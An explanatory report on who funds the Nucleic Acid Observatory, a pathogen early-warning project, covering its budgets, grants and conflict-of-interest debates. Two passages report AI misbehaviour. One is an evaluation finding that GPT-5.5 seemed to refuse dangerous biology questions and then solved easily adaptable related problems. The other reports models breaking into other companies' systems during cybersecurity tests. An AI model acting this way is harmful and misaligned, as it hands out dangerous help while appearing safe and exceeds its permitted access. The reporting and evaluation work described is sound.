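# Who funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, and why

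## What is the Nucleic Acid Observatory, and what does it spend money on?

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) is an American early-warning project for pandemics. Its staff and partners collect wastewater and nasal swabs, read the genetic material in them, and search the results for dangerous new viruses, including engineered ones. Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the project in 2021. It now belongs to SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which renamed it SecureBio Detection in March 2026. Most of its money comes from philanthropy. The longest-standing donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of the company OpenAI, added $17.2 million.

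### From sample to alarm

Most disease monitoring can find only pathogens that someone specified in advance. A PCR test, the kind that became familiar during COVID-19, copies one chosen stretch of one pathogen's genome until there is enough of it to measure. If the sample holds a different pathogen instead, the result is negative. Bradshaw, McLaren and Gopal (2022) made this limitation their main complaint about existing surveillance in *Announcing the Nucleic Acid Observatory project for early detection of catastrophic biothreats*. The Nucleic Acid Observatory worries most about a "stealth" pathogen, which would spread widely without distinctive symptoms before causing serious harm, so nobody would know to design a test for it.

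The NAO instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the DNA and RNA in a sample without choosing beforehand what to look for. It sequences both wastewater and nasal swabs. A small bottle of wastewater from a treatment plant carries traces of a whole city, but any one virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in it. Nasal swabs come from far fewer people, and the project employs field samplers in Boston to go out and ask for them. SecureBio (2026) reported that the samplers had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026. The laboratory pools the swabs and sequences them together.

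Laboratory staff then extract the nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), using methods that favour viruses, for example by exploiting their small size relative to human and bacterial cells. A sequencing machine reads the extract and produces read pairs, each made up of two short sequences from the ends of one fragment. Sequencing is usually priced per billion read pairs. Wastewater is so dilute that each sample needs a large number of them. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which two ordinary 35-millilitre samples took a billion read pairs each.

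Software has to pick out anything alarming from this mostly harmless sequence data. The NAO's first operational detector looks for reads in which viral sequence sits directly next to sequence that doesn't belong there, as can happen when an engineer splices foreign material into a genome. A second detector, which the team was preparing for use in early 2025, tracks how abundant each virus is over time and flags those that are increasing. It relies on a database of known viral sequences. The project's stated goal is pathogen-agnostic detection, which does not depend on a list of known pathogens, but the team was still researching how to achieve this for growth detection.

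A flag is only a handful of short reads, so an analyst has to check it. To give the analyst more evidence, another program joins the flagged reads to others that overlap them, reconstructing more of the surrounding genome. As the volume of data grew, it looked as if reviewers might soon have more flags than they could check. SecureBio's two divisions then worked together to set up AI models to handle the clear-cut cases, which cut the human workload by about 80%.

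In a test in autumn 2024, collaborators at the University of Missouri added three kinds of engineered viral particle to samples, and the detection software reached between 79% and 89% of optimal performance. The finds that SecureBio has reported from real sewage are all of familiar diseases. The NAO and its partner laboratories, a network called CASPER, picked up a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, and had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. SecureBio acknowledges that it can't calculate the network's sensitivity without knowing how many cases it missed. A full sequence can also help to identify where a virus came from. The network found mumps virus downstream of an international airport, and its genome exactly matched a vaccine strain used only outside the United States. The likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller rather than an outbreak.

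SecureBio acknowledges that PCR still scales up faster than any other method once people know what they are looking for. Sequencing is also slow. In mid-2026 the NAO needed about fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result. Jeff Kaufman, who leads the team, put the practical limit of current technology at close to three days in a comment that August on the announcement by Bradshaw and colleagues. Shipping takes about three quarters of a day, preparation half a day, the sequencing run a full day, and data processing a few hours.

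### From MIT to SecureBio

Which institution receives a grant for the NAO depends on the year. In 2021 the project existed only at MIT, so donors gave to the university. SecureBio was founded in 2022, and for the next two years the NAO was a joint project of the nonprofit and Esvelt's group. SecureBio spent only $65,400 on the NAO between June and December 2022, according to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a digest of the nonprofit's tax filings. In spring 2022, Bradshaw and colleagues had described their team as well funded and growing rapidly, so MIT was presumably still paying most of the cost.

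The project moved to SecureBio in phases. Its leaders planned to finish the move by the end of 2024 and completed it that November. SecureBio dropped the separate name in March 2026 because, in a large share of calls, new contacts asked how the NAO and SecureBio were related. The new name presents the project as a division alongside the organisation's other one, SecureBio AI, which evaluates AI models for biological risks.

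This history makes the NAO's funding harder to trace. Grants for the same work are listed under two recipients, MIT and SecureBio, and a gift to SecureBio does not necessarily fund the NAO, because the nonprofit has always had other projects.

### The 2025 budget

The most detailed public account of the Nucleic Acid Observatory's (NAO's) costs is a November 2024 fundraising appeal, in which the NAO projected spending $2.2 million in 2025 if it continued at its current level. The rounded line items add up to $2.25 million, and the shares below are based on that total. The last column is an inference from what each item pays for.

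| Line | Amount | Share | Does it grow with sequencing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1.3 million | 58% | Only indirectly |
| Pilot detection system | $520,000 | 23% | Yes, almost in proportion |
| SecureBio overhead | $125,000 | 6% | Not directly |
| Wet-lab consumables | $120,000 | 5% | Yes, with the number of samples |
| Computing | $100,000 | 4% | Yes, with the volume of data |
| Laboratory space | $85,000 | 4% | In steps, when the lab runs out of room |
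| Office space | none | none | Open Philanthropy provided it free |

Nine people worked on the NAO full time. Six, including two laboratory scientists, built and ran the pilot warning system. The other three, all computational staff, developed methods for threats the pilot could not yet detect. The staff budget works out to about $144,000 per person. The project had $2.2 million in hand or firmly promised, enough to run for twelve months.

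On these figures, about a third of the budget, $740,000, varies with the amount of sequencing. According to the appeal, wastewater sequencing was costing $470,000 a year, and moving to weekly sequencing would raise that to $940,000. Expanding the swab work to daily sampling would add about $100,000 a year. A swab programme also needs people in the field, so part of its cost depends on the number of swabs rather than the number of reads. By November 2025, SecureBio had four field samplers working most weekdays (SecureBio, 2025).

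The projection was soon out of date, because in February 2025 Open Philanthropy made a grant, mostly for sequencing, that was larger than the whole planned budget for the year. The University of Missouri laboratory that handled much of the NAO's wastewater produced 136 billion read pairs in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, that laboratory and a second one, Broad Clinical Labs, produced 487 billion, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). By June 2026 the team was processing more than 50 billion a week, as Kaufman wrote in a job advertisement, *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (2026). In April 2025 the NAO gave a price of just under $1,000 per billion read pairs. At that rate, 50 billion a week costs up to $2.6 million a year, which is more than the table's total. This figure is rough, since prices change and the NAO's partners may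 bear some of the cost, but it shows how far sequencing had overtaken salaries as the main use of additional money.

SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning* reports that by August 2026 the laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week. It was running well below that because of the cost of flow cells (the disposable cartridges in which a sequencing machine reads samples) and other consumables.

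Costs not directly tied to sequencing have also risen. SecureBio announced five hires for the detection team over the winter of 2025–26. From April 2026 it took 7,500 square feet of its own laboratory space in Cambridge because it had outgrown a shared facility in Boston. The two engineering posts in Kaufman's advertisement carried salaries of $165,000 to $190,000 and $195,000 to $220,000. Both involved making data processing faster and able to handle more data, so staff costs also depend partly on how much the project sequences.

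SecureBio's tax filings cover the whole organisation, not just the NAO. Total expenses were $2.85 million in 2023 and $4.25 million in 2024, according to figures reproduced by Impala. Salaries and benefits nearly doubled, to $1.37 million, and 48% of the 2024 total went to outside service providers. The 2023 filing, excerpted in Intellispect's *Securebio Inc*, lists eight employees and three projects: the NAO, software to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and research on the safety of germicidal ultraviolet light. The four contractors named in that filing were all software developers. These figures don't isolate the NAO's share, and for the years before the move was complete they would omit whatever MIT spent.

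### How Open Philanthropy gives

Open Philanthropy's announcements nearly always say that it "recommended" a grant, because outside funding partners make the payments. By Open Philanthropy's account, an investigator on its staff usually spends one to three months developing a proposal with the prospective grantee, then writes up the case for senior leadership. If they approve, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to a funding partner, which does its own legal checks and pays the grant. In 2023 this last stage took a median of 25 days for American nonprofits and 52 for universities. The partners have paid more than 99.5% of over 3,500 recommended grants.

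The partner is often Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures had no employees in 2025 and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. The two organizations are closely linked, since Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs, cover its running costs, and sit on its boards, with Tuna as chair. Other grants go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that pays out on the donor's advice.

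The same money can therefore appear under two funders' names. Open Philanthropy's website and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* describe the February 2025 grant in almost identical words, and anyone who added the two entries together would count it twice. Tax records show only the payer. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, which draws on such records for 2023 and 2024, puts Good Ventures at the top of its list of SecureBio's donors and does not include Open Philanthropy.

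Open Philanthropy normally publishes a short page about each grant. Communications staff draft it, the investigator approves it, and the grantee sometimes sees it before publication. *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* allows exceptions for safety, privacy, or cases where publicity would help a grantee's opponents. The pages are good evidence of how much went to whom and for what purpose, but poor evidence of why Open Philanthropy chose to make the grant. The page for the February 2025 grant is three sentences long, and the investigator's argument for the grant went to Open Philanthropy's internal decision-makers.

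A grantee can spend general support on any of its work, but can spend a restricted grant only on a stated project. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* requires a grantee that has not spent all of a restricted grant by its end date to ask for an extension or return the rest. Coefficient Giving also limits indirect costs, such as administration, to 10% of direct costs at universities and typically 15% elsewhere. SecureBio's overhead charge in the 2025 budget was about 6% of the other budget items combined, well below the limit.

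When the NAO published its appeal, it had a large general-support grant, meant to last several years, that could cover salaries. It relied on a series of smaller restricted grants for sample collection and sequencing, and the current one would run out around the end of February 2025. The NAO planned to request the next grant in early December and expected an answer in January. It told prospective donors that it did not know how likely a renewal was.

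## How much has Open Philanthropy given, and for what?

Open Philanthropy was funding Kevin Esvelt before the NAO existed. In March 2019 it recommended $1 million over two years for his research at the MIT Media Lab, on subjects ranging from global catastrophic risks to animal welfare. The table starts with the renewal of that grant in March 2021, the year the NAO began, and lists the later grants that may have paid for some of the project.

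| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MIT Media Lab | $1,000,000 | Two years | Esvelt's work on biosecurity |
| By March 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $451,571 (four grants) | Not stated | Collaboration with Sculpting Evolution |
| March 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | Not stated | Support for Sculpting Evolution |
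| November 2022 | SecureBio | $1,420,937 | Three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | $2,648,881 | Three years | Esvelt's biosecurity research, mainly early detection |
| After December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | $264,000 | Gift | Sculpting Evolution's research and related activities |
| August 2023 | SecureBio | $570,000 | Not stated | Jeff Kaufman's project on early-warning systems |
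| November 2024 | SecureBio | $4,000,000 | Three years | General support |
| February 2025 | SecureBio | $3,430,000 | One year | Scaling up the NAO's sequencing, and research on early warning |

It is hard to tell how much of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIT went to the NAO. Open Philanthropy described the March 2021 grant only as support for work "on topics related to biosecurity", so it may have paid for the NAO's first months as well as the group's other work. The December 2022 grant is more clearly tied to the NAO, since its stated purpose was research "primarily focused on early detection of biosecurity threats". But it ran for three years and the NAO left MIT after two, so some of the last year's money may have gone to Esvelt's other research. Open Philanthropy later added the $264,000 gift, which may not have funded the NAO at all.

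Esvelt's group also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles purchases and hiring for university researchers. Good Ventures lists four grants for this collaboration, totalling $451,571. Open Philanthropy has a separate entry for $100,000. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Support for Kevin Esvelt's Research*, an entry in the online database Longterm Wiki, dates the $100,000 to March 2022. It could be one of the four grants, so the group received about $450,000 this way if it is, and about $550,000 if it isn't.

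Open Philanthropy's first grant to SecureBio was not tied to any particular project, and SecureBio was spending very little on the NAO when it received the money. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant for Kaufman's project at $340,000, then raised the amount to $570,000 in October 2024. The extra $230,000 probably kept the sequencing going over that winter. The sequencing grant then in use was due to run out around the end of February 2025, and five months of the pilot system, at the budgeted $520,000 a year, would cost $217,000.

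The largest grant came the following month. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* describes $4 million over three years, or about $1.33 million a year. That is almost the same as the NAO's staff budget for 2025, though SecureBio had other staff to pay from the same grant. Open Philanthropy has also funded SecureBio's AI work separately, and none of that money went to the NAO. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how groups of human experts score on a virology test designed for AI models.

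### Three totals

Any total for the NAO depends on how much of the broader money one counts.

- **$4.0 million** counts only the two SecureBio grants that name early warning, $570,000 and $3.43 million. It assumes that the NAO received nothing from MIT's grants or from SecureBio's general funds. This is certainly too low, because the NAO itself counted general support among its sources of income.
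- **$6.65 million** adds the December 2022 grant to MIT. It assumes that "primarily" meant "entirely", and that all three years of the money went to the NAO even though the project left MIT during the second half of the term.
- **$12.1 million** adds SecureBio's two broader grants, of $1.42 million and $4 million. It assumes that SecureBio spent nothing from them on screening DNA orders, germicidal light or AI evaluation, so it is too high.

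The true figure is probably between the last two. The remaining MIT and Berkeley grants in the table would add at most $1.8 million, and some of the March 2021 grant may belong in the count. All three totals leave out the office space that Open Philanthropy provided for free.

### What the 2025 grant was for

In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory announced a one-year grant of "$3M" from Open Philanthropy, which lists the grant as $3.43 million. The announcement covered only the largest part, $3.03 million for wastewater sequencing. The rest was $350,000 for improving laboratory methods and exploring other ways to detect pathogens, and $50,000 in reserve in case the data showed something alarming enough to need a rapid response.

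The sequencing money was meant to pay for three runs a week on the largest flow cell for Illumina's NovaSeq X machine. Each run yields roughly 25 billion read pairs, so the target was about 75 billion a week, split between the NAO's own operation and the University of Missouri. At the end of 2024 the project was doing one run every other week. The NAO estimated that one run a week would cost $940,000 a year, so three a week would cost about $2.8 million, close to what Open Philanthropy provided.

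Falling sequencing prices made this affordable. The NAO was paying about an eighth of what it had assumed two years earlier, when it first modelled the cost of detection. At that assumed price of about $8,000 per billion read pairs, $3.03 million would have bought about 380 billion read pairs, or about five weeks of sequencing at the target rate.

In its November 2024 appeal to donors, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) used a simulation to argue for more sequencing. It estimated that its pilot could flag an obviously engineered virus, but probably not before most people had caught it. Weekly sequencing runs would flag the median simulated outbreak once between 1% and 3% of people in the monitored areas had ever been infected. The NAO wanted to get below 1%. These estimates assume that people shed the virus into sewage as they do influenza or SARS-CoV-2. When the NAO compared wastewater with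 nasal swabs in mid-2025, it found common cold viruses harder to detect in sewage than SARS-CoV-2, so the same amount of sequencing would catch a virus of that kind later.

### What the money produced

| Measure | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sites | 8, in four metropolitan areas (end of 2024) | 31, in 19 cities (November 2025) |
| Read pairs a week | About 12 billion (end of 2024) | About 37 billion (April–June 2025); over 50 billion (June 2026) |
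| Nasal swabs | 728 people in three months (January–March 2025) | 300–800 a week (November 2025) |

The number of wastewater sites nearly quadrupled in less than a year. SecureBio reported 31 sites in 19 cities in November 2025, though the Nucleic Acid Observatory's page on its partner network, CASPER, listed 20 cities two weeks earlier. The grant was not solely responsible for this growth, since partner laboratories collect many of the samples and some have their own funding. The network's public data up to December 2025 come from sites in nine states that serve 13 million people. By March 2026, according to SecureBio, CASPER had produced most of the metagenomic wastewater data in the main American public archive.

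Sequencing grew several times over but fell short of the target. The two laboratories produced 487 billion read pairs in the second quarter of 2025, or 37 billion a week, half of what three runs should yield. The NAO was still building up then, early in the grant. A year later, Kaufman wrote in a job advertisement that the rate was more than 50 billion a week, about two-thirds of the target. In August 2026 SecureBio set a goal of averaging 80 billion a week with the OpenAI Foundation's money, roughly the volume that the NAO had hoped to reach in 2025.

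By then, the price of consumables was limiting how much the NAO could sequence, as SecureBio acknowledged. The laboratory could handle more than 80 samples a week, and CASPER typically sequences each sample to a depth of about a billion read pairs, so the laboratory could already support 80 billion read pairs a week. More money would have produced more data almost at once. That had been less clear in early 2025, when the NAO still had to find sites and hire people.

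Swab collection also expanded, although the $3.03 million was for wastewater. The NAO spent the first quarter of 2025 deciding whether to scale up the swab programme or shut it down, and chose to scale it up. By July, field samplers were collecting 100 to 200 swabs each day they went out. SecureBio collected three-quarters of its first 16,000 swabs in the 2025–26 respiratory season.

More data also allowed a harder test of the detection software. By July 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory had run its detector for engineered sequences on 892 billion read pairs. The detector picked out 413 clusters of reads for a person to examine. Most were false alarms, but 43 came from harmless engineered genomes. Most of those 43 were contamination from the Missouri laboratory's other work with viral vectors, the modified viruses that biologists use to carry genes into cells. One earlier find was a piece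 of engineered cytomegalovirus from vaccine research near a sampling site. These results show that the detector can find engineered material that nobody planted as a test, but they give little evidence of how early it would catch an outbreak.

The NAO had also been developing a version of its growth detector that needs no database of known viruses. When the team tried it on a larger volume of data, 84 billion read pairs from one city, it found growing organisms, but so many short sequences were increasing exponentially that the software could not piece them all together. The team moved its effort to methods it thought it could put into use sooner.

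### A wider remit, and perhaps another grant

In August 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) advertised four senior or specialist posts, explaining that it had "recently received funding from Open Philanthropy to expand our scope" from detecting a threat to making sure somebody acts on the detection. A head of partnerships would win government and commercial contracts and recruit more sampling sites. A head of biosecurity response would plan whom to contact, and how, when the system found something serious. The other two posts were for a scientist to investigate flagged sequences and a head of laboratory science. By November the NAO had people leading partnerships, response and laboratory work.

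It is not clear which grant paid for this. The February 2025 funding included nothing for new managers, and only its $50,000 reserve was for response. The November 2024 general support could have covered the salaries, but the NAO probably wouldn't have called it recent nine months later. The most likely explanation is another grant that Open Philanthropy had not published. However, Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio* put Coefficient Giving's total for the organisation at about $9.4 million in February 2026, which matches the four SecureBio grants in the table without another sizeable grant.

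The NAO was still sequencing heavily in the summer of 2026, but this does not prove that Open Philanthropy renewed its one-year grant. At the prices the NAO reported, $3.03 million would buy at least 3 trillion read pairs, enough for more than eighty weeks at 37 billion a week or about sixty weeks at 50 billion. By running below its target, the NAO could have made the grant last into the middle of 2026 or beyond, if Open Philanthropy agreed to extend the term. The NAO's complaint about the price of consumables would be consistent with rationing a fixed sum.

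Coefficient Giving remained the main donor. In March 2026, SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* described SecureBio's work in the CASPER network as "primarily funded by Coefficient Giving". SecureBio also used a Coefficient Giving grant to pay for sequencing at the University of Missouri, so a cut in that funding would have affected at least one partner too.

### Relying on one funder

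The NAO explained how this dependence affected other donors in its November 2024 appeal. The problem is fungibility, the risk that one donor's gift leads another to give less. If someone gives the NAO $100,000 and Open Philanthropy then cuts its next grant by the same amount, the NAO is no better off, and the donor has in effect given the money to Open Philanthropy.

The NAO did not expect more general support for at least another year, so it thought outside gifts towards salaries would let the team grow when it otherwise couldn't. It could not tell whether a gift for sequencing would keep the pilot running if the next funding request failed, or simply replace money that was coming anyway. It therefore did not seek money for the pilot, and promised to spend donations elsewhere unless a donor specifically asked to fund it.

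The NAO also wanted money to hire another computational researcher, someone to work full time on partnerships, and perhaps a laboratory technician by mid-2025. It wanted some unrestricted funding as well. Flexible funds had let it start collecting swabs soon after it saw their promise, without raising a grant first.

The caution about sequencing proved justified. Within three months, Open Philanthropy approved more than six times the $470,000 a year that the NAO had been spending on wastewater sequencing, so a donor who had insisted on paying for sequencing in late 2024 would probably have changed very little. The reasoning about salaries proved less accurate. The partnerships post was one of the hires the NAO wanted outside money for, but by August 2025 it was recruiting for that post with new money from Open Philanthropy. A donor who had funded the post in November would have brought the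 appointment forward by some months. That has some value in a project concerned with speed, but less than the lasting addition the appeal had led donors to expect.

The NAO also argued that even if a gift displaced Open Philanthropy's money, it would make the project more stable and independent by spreading its income across more donors. This is sound in principle, but only large gifts make a difference. The autumn campaign raised $17,000, less than 1% of the next year's planned budget. In March 2026 SecureBio was still seeking money to shorten its turnaround time. The OpenAI Foundation's grant that August was five times the size of the largest grant Open Philanthropy had listed for the NAO.

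## Who else has paid, and have governments contributed?

The OpenAI Foundation is the only donor besides Open Philanthropy known to have given the NAO millions of dollars. Individuals have given far less. The NAO's founders originally planned for governments to fund it, but public money for this kind of work has mostly gone to government agencies' own programmes.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million

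The grant grew out of a meeting in May 2025 between Jeff Kaufman, who leads the NAO, and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit was thinking about how to prepare for AI models that could help attackers cause a pandemic. When Kaufman shared notes from a call with him, the NAO team's main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways, but other companies were pushing ahead, so the danger would have remained even if OpenAI had stopped. He kept talking to Shavit, who introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the foundation, and the talks continued there until SecureBio announced the grant in August 2026.

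SecureBio plans to use the money over one year. It aims to get results within three days of taking a sample instead of fourteen, average 80 billion read pairs a week, and collect swabs in three more cities. Most of the time saved should come from better organisation rather than new research. The NAO will speed up sample transport, automate sample preparation for sequencing, and use large amounts of computing power in short bursts. Kaufman's estimates for the separate steps add up to nearly two and a half days, so the three-day target leaves little room for delays.

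The grant also pays for tests of the system. Laboratory staff will check whether the process, from sample to result, systematically misses any class of virus. NAO staff and outside consultants will "red-team" the system, looking for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

The OpenAI Foundation's one-year grant is larger than the highest estimate of what Open Philanthropy has given the NAO since 2021 ($12.1 million), and nearly eight times what the NAO planned to spend in 2025. Extra sequencing accounts for only part of the increase. At the NAO's 2025 prices, sequencing 80 billion read pairs a week would cost about $4.2 million a year, a quarter of the grant. SecureBio's announcement does not break down the other $13 million. Some of it may pay for speed, since a laboratory that needs results quickly cannot always wait for enough samples to fill a large flow cell.

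Kaufman thought that refusing money connected to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months, and that refusing money connected to any AI company would have been much harder. He counted donations from Anthropic's employees as connected, and thought that money from Coefficient Giving probably was too. He expected that without any of this money, the NAO would have had to shrink drastically or take on work it considered less valuable to satisfy other funders.

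### Can SecureBio still judge OpenAI's models fairly?

SecureBio's AI division tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, sometimes before their release. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is its stake in the company, and the two have almost identical boards. An evaluator might therefore worry that a harsh assessment would cost the NAO its next grant from the foundation. Kaufman raised this problem himself when SecureBio announced the foundation's funding.

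SecureBio's main protection is to keep the divisions apart. They have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's assessments before they go out. SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account. It may spend the money only on Detection, a restriction that Kaufman wanted and the foundation made a condition. Shavit also asked to review SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies. The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say. Kaufman has promised to speak publicly, and to resign if necessary, if anyone uses the NAO's funding to pressure the evaluators.

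The best evidence that this works comes from April 2026, when the AI division assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The division's leaders knew that the foundation had been encouraging about the grant but had not yet decided on it, and they still published a serious criticism. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question, then gave a solution to a related problem, which a user could easily adapt to the original question. Kaufman called the safeguards on those benchmarks "illusory".

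SecureBio was therefore willing to publish a damaging finding with millions of dollars at stake. One critical report is weaker evidence against the risk that worries Kaufman more, a gradual drift towards generosity that nobody asks for. Separate budgets also offer only limited protection, because both divisions belong to the same nonprofit. SecureBio spent $4.25 million in total in 2024, about a quarter of what the foundation is now giving one division for one year.

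AI companies also pay SecureBio more directly. A company usually pays for assessments of its own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. That money goes to SecureBio's AI division rather than the NAO, but Kaufman considers it a closer tie than the grant. He worries most about access, because the companies decide who may test a model, for how long, and whether testers can switch off its safeguards to see what it is capable of. Evaluators who want to keep that access have a reason to avoid offending the companies, regardless of who pays for sequencing. Kaufman would like governments to make these evaluations compulsory.

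One critic replied to Kaufman that a multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence. Kaufman answered that the NAO had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a mistake. The critic has a point, because the NAO will probably be looking for more money in 2027, while the AI division is assessing OpenAI's newer models.

### Could the grant make AI companies less careful?

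Kaufman also worries that better defences could weaken a company's motive to prevent harm. If OpenAI expects somebody else to catch an engineered pathogen early, it might put less effort into stopping its models from helping to create one. He thinks this effect is real but small compared with the legal, moral and reputational reasons for having safeguards. The NAO would only give earlier warning of an attack, and it wouldn't address some other routes to large-scale biological harm.

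He also argues that the objection would justify too much. If defences did more harm than good by making people complacent, it would make sense to fund work that visibly increased the danger, such as hunting for new viruses, to frighten others into acting. He regards that as a terrible idea. But a critic could think that this particular donor gets too much in return without believing that all defences backfire.

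Kaufman's largest worry about the grant is that it could give OpenAI political cover. The company could point to the foundation's generosity when the public or regulators demanded more expensive precautions. OpenAI's public biodefence plan already lists "building earlier warning systems" as one of its five pillars. Kaufman replies that the foundation could have bought much better publicity by rebuilding storm-damaged schools or giving local children free entry to museums, since many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction. That is a good answer about the general public, but a less convincing one about officials who work on biological risks, because they are the people most likely to be impressed by a grant like this one.

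The critic who wanted a longer grant also doubted that law or reputation would restrain OpenAI, and feared that the NAO was giving it licence to develop more dangerous biological capabilities. In the month before SecureBio's announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The critic thought the whole AI race was built by people who each decided that their own contribution made little difference.

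Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that existing pressures would not stop it from doing very dangerous work. He still thought the grant was "a rounding error" beside the commercial incentives, and asked how turning it down would make the company more cautious. If OpenAI will push ahead regardless, as the critic believed, it hardly needs encouragement from the NAO. That argument does not settle the question of political cover, which depends on how governments react. On that point, Kaufman asks people to keep pressuring AI companies and to campaign for regulation. He says he gives more than half his income to work of this kind.

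### Smaller donors and help in kind

The NAO's appeal to individual donors in autumn 2024 raised $17,000. Kaufman has also mentioned funding from Anthropic employees, without giving an amount. He sees the same conflict of interest in that funding, since SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models as well.

Other organisations have contributed services to joint projects. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of genetic sequence from wastewater, which the NAO and its university partners had collected over six months. The paper credits Prime Intellect, a company that employs two of its authors, with computing support, and three researchers at the University of Missouri and the University of California, Irvine, with the sequencing. Training used 32 high-end Nvidia chips. This help made the model possible, but it was not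 income for the NAO.

No government agency appears in those acknowledgements, and SecureBio's August 2026 announcement doesn't name one either. The announcement credits the NAO's earlier expansion to "Coefficient Giving and others", and mentions government funders only as people who might want to know what a larger system would cost. The NAO's declared support is therefore private, though that doesn't rule out a government contract or public money that reached the project indirectly through its partners at public universities.

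### What the founders wanted governments to build

The original plan was far too expensive for philanthropy to fund. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (McLaren, Marblestone and Esvelt, 2021) proposed sequencing sewage and river water to find anything spreading exponentially, including invasive species. The American pilot would have covered 328 ports of entry and 378 river basins. It would have cost $760 million to set up, then about $700 million a year to run for three years.

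More than four-fifths of the running cost was for sequencing. The estimate assumed three samples per site per day, a billion reads per sample, and a price of $750 per billion reads:

706 sites × 3 samples × 365 days × $750 ≈ $580 million a year

Salaries added $71 million and rent $35 million. The estimate assumed that a run of two billion reads would cost $1,500, well below the roughly $4,000 that laboratories were paying in 2021. That assumption turned out to be reasonable, since by 2025 the NAO was paying just under $1,000 per billion read pairs. The estimate for the river-basin half of the pilot was probably too high, because the cost table included three samples a day while the executive summary proposed only biweekly sampling.

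The proposal is inconsistent about the cost of a full system. Its main text gives $5–15 billion a year. Its executive summary describes two versions, one with 1,470 sites for $5.3 billion up front and $3 billion a year, and one with 5,013 sites for $18.4 billion up front and $10.4 billion a year. The larger version's annual cost is about the size of the global DNA sequencing market, which the proposal estimates at $8–12 billion. It justifies this spending by comparing it with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 had cost the United States.

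By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's grant would pay for about nine days of the pilot.

Later proposals from the NAO's staff were much cheaper. Simon Grimm, then at the NAO, wrote one for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, asked the federal government for up to $100 million a year. Of this, $80 million would go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency:

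- **$44 million** for swabbing travellers at 20 airports, which Grimm expected to reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers.
- **$10 million** for sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports, with detection before 0.04% of travellers were infected.
- **$26 million** for sequencing samples from patients with respiratory illness who had tested negative for known pathogens.

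The plan was cheaper largely because CDC already collected many of the samples. According to Grimm, CDC could spend its money for analysing them only on tests for particular pathogens. The detection figures come from simulations, so they are less certain than their precision suggests. Grimm also wanted the Defense Department to pay companies and nonprofits to develop detection software, work the NAO could have bid for.

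### What happened to Biothreat Radar?

Grimm's proposal was meant to shape Biothreat Radar, a programme that the Trump administration had already announced. The programme would expand metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry and in public health laboratories. The administration first requested it for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Kyrylenko (2025) quotes two amounts that together would have raised spending by $52 million, in *CDC's Biothreat Radar*, a New American article hostile to the plan.

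| CDC budget line | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Received for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Molecular Detection | $40.0 million | $66.0 million | $43.0 million | $66.0 million |
| Travel and Port Health Protection | $53.8 million | $79.8 million | $57.8 million | $79.8 million |
| **Total** | **$93.8 million** | **$145.8 million** | **$100.8 million** | **$145.8 million** |

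The two lines rose by only $7 million. CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* has no separate entry for Biothreat Radar, so some of that money may have gone to other work. By contrast, funding for CDC's older sewage-monitoring programme, which had relied on temporary COVID-19 money, looked safe after the president signed the year's spending law in February 2026, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026).

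The administration tried again in CDC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, which requests another $45 million for Biothreat Radar. CDC's detailed budget table shows that this would bring both lines to exactly the level the administration had wanted a year earlier, although the request looks smaller than the first. The same budget would cut the main emergency preparedness programme for state and local health departments from $735 million to $350 million. CDC might then detect an outbreak sooner, but the departments that have to respond would have less money to do so.

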